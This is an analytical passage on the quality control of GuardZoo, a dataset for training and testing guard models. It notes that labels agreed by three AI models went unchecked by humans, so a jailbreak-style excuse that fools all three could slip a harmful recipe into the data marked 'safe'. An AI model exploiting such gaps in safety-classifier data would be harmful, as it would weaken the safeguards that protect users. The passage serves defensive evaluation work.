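*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality control for GuardZoo, a dataset for training and testing guard models, in more detail than most papers do. GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets, including WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. Three AI models from different companies relabelled every conversation. The team accepted a label when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the type of harm, which settled 20,133 conversations. Annotators from a data-service company judged the other 12,327.

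The company used a stable group of 20 to 30 annotators, who had to complete training and pass an exam. The researchers reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations and sent work back if a batch or an annotator had a high error rate. After that, the team checked a random sample of new labels every day.

This process avoids several of the problems described above. The group is small and stable, so a bad label is easy to trace. Daily random checks can catch an annotator whose work gets worse after the first batch, provided the checks cover individual labels from every annotator. With 25 annotators, the first batch would contain only about eight conversations from each. Eight checks have an 83 per cent chance of exposing someone who gets a fifth of the labels wrong, but they are little use against rarer errors.

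Mo and colleagues don't report how many labels they checked each day, how many errors they found or what error rate led to rejection. Without those figures, nobody can calculate an upper bound on dangerous mislabels. If the daily checks found no dangerous mislabels, they would have to cover about 360 labels in total to support an upper bound of 100 among the labels that people made, or about 3,200 to support a bound of ten.

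The larger gap is in the 20,133 labels on which the AI models agreed, because the described process includes no human check of them. Using models from three companies reduces the risk that they share a weakness, but if an excuse fools all three, a recipe enters the dataset as "safe" without a person reading it. Checking about 590 of these labels at random would have taken an expert 20 hours and been enough to support a bound of 100 mislabels.
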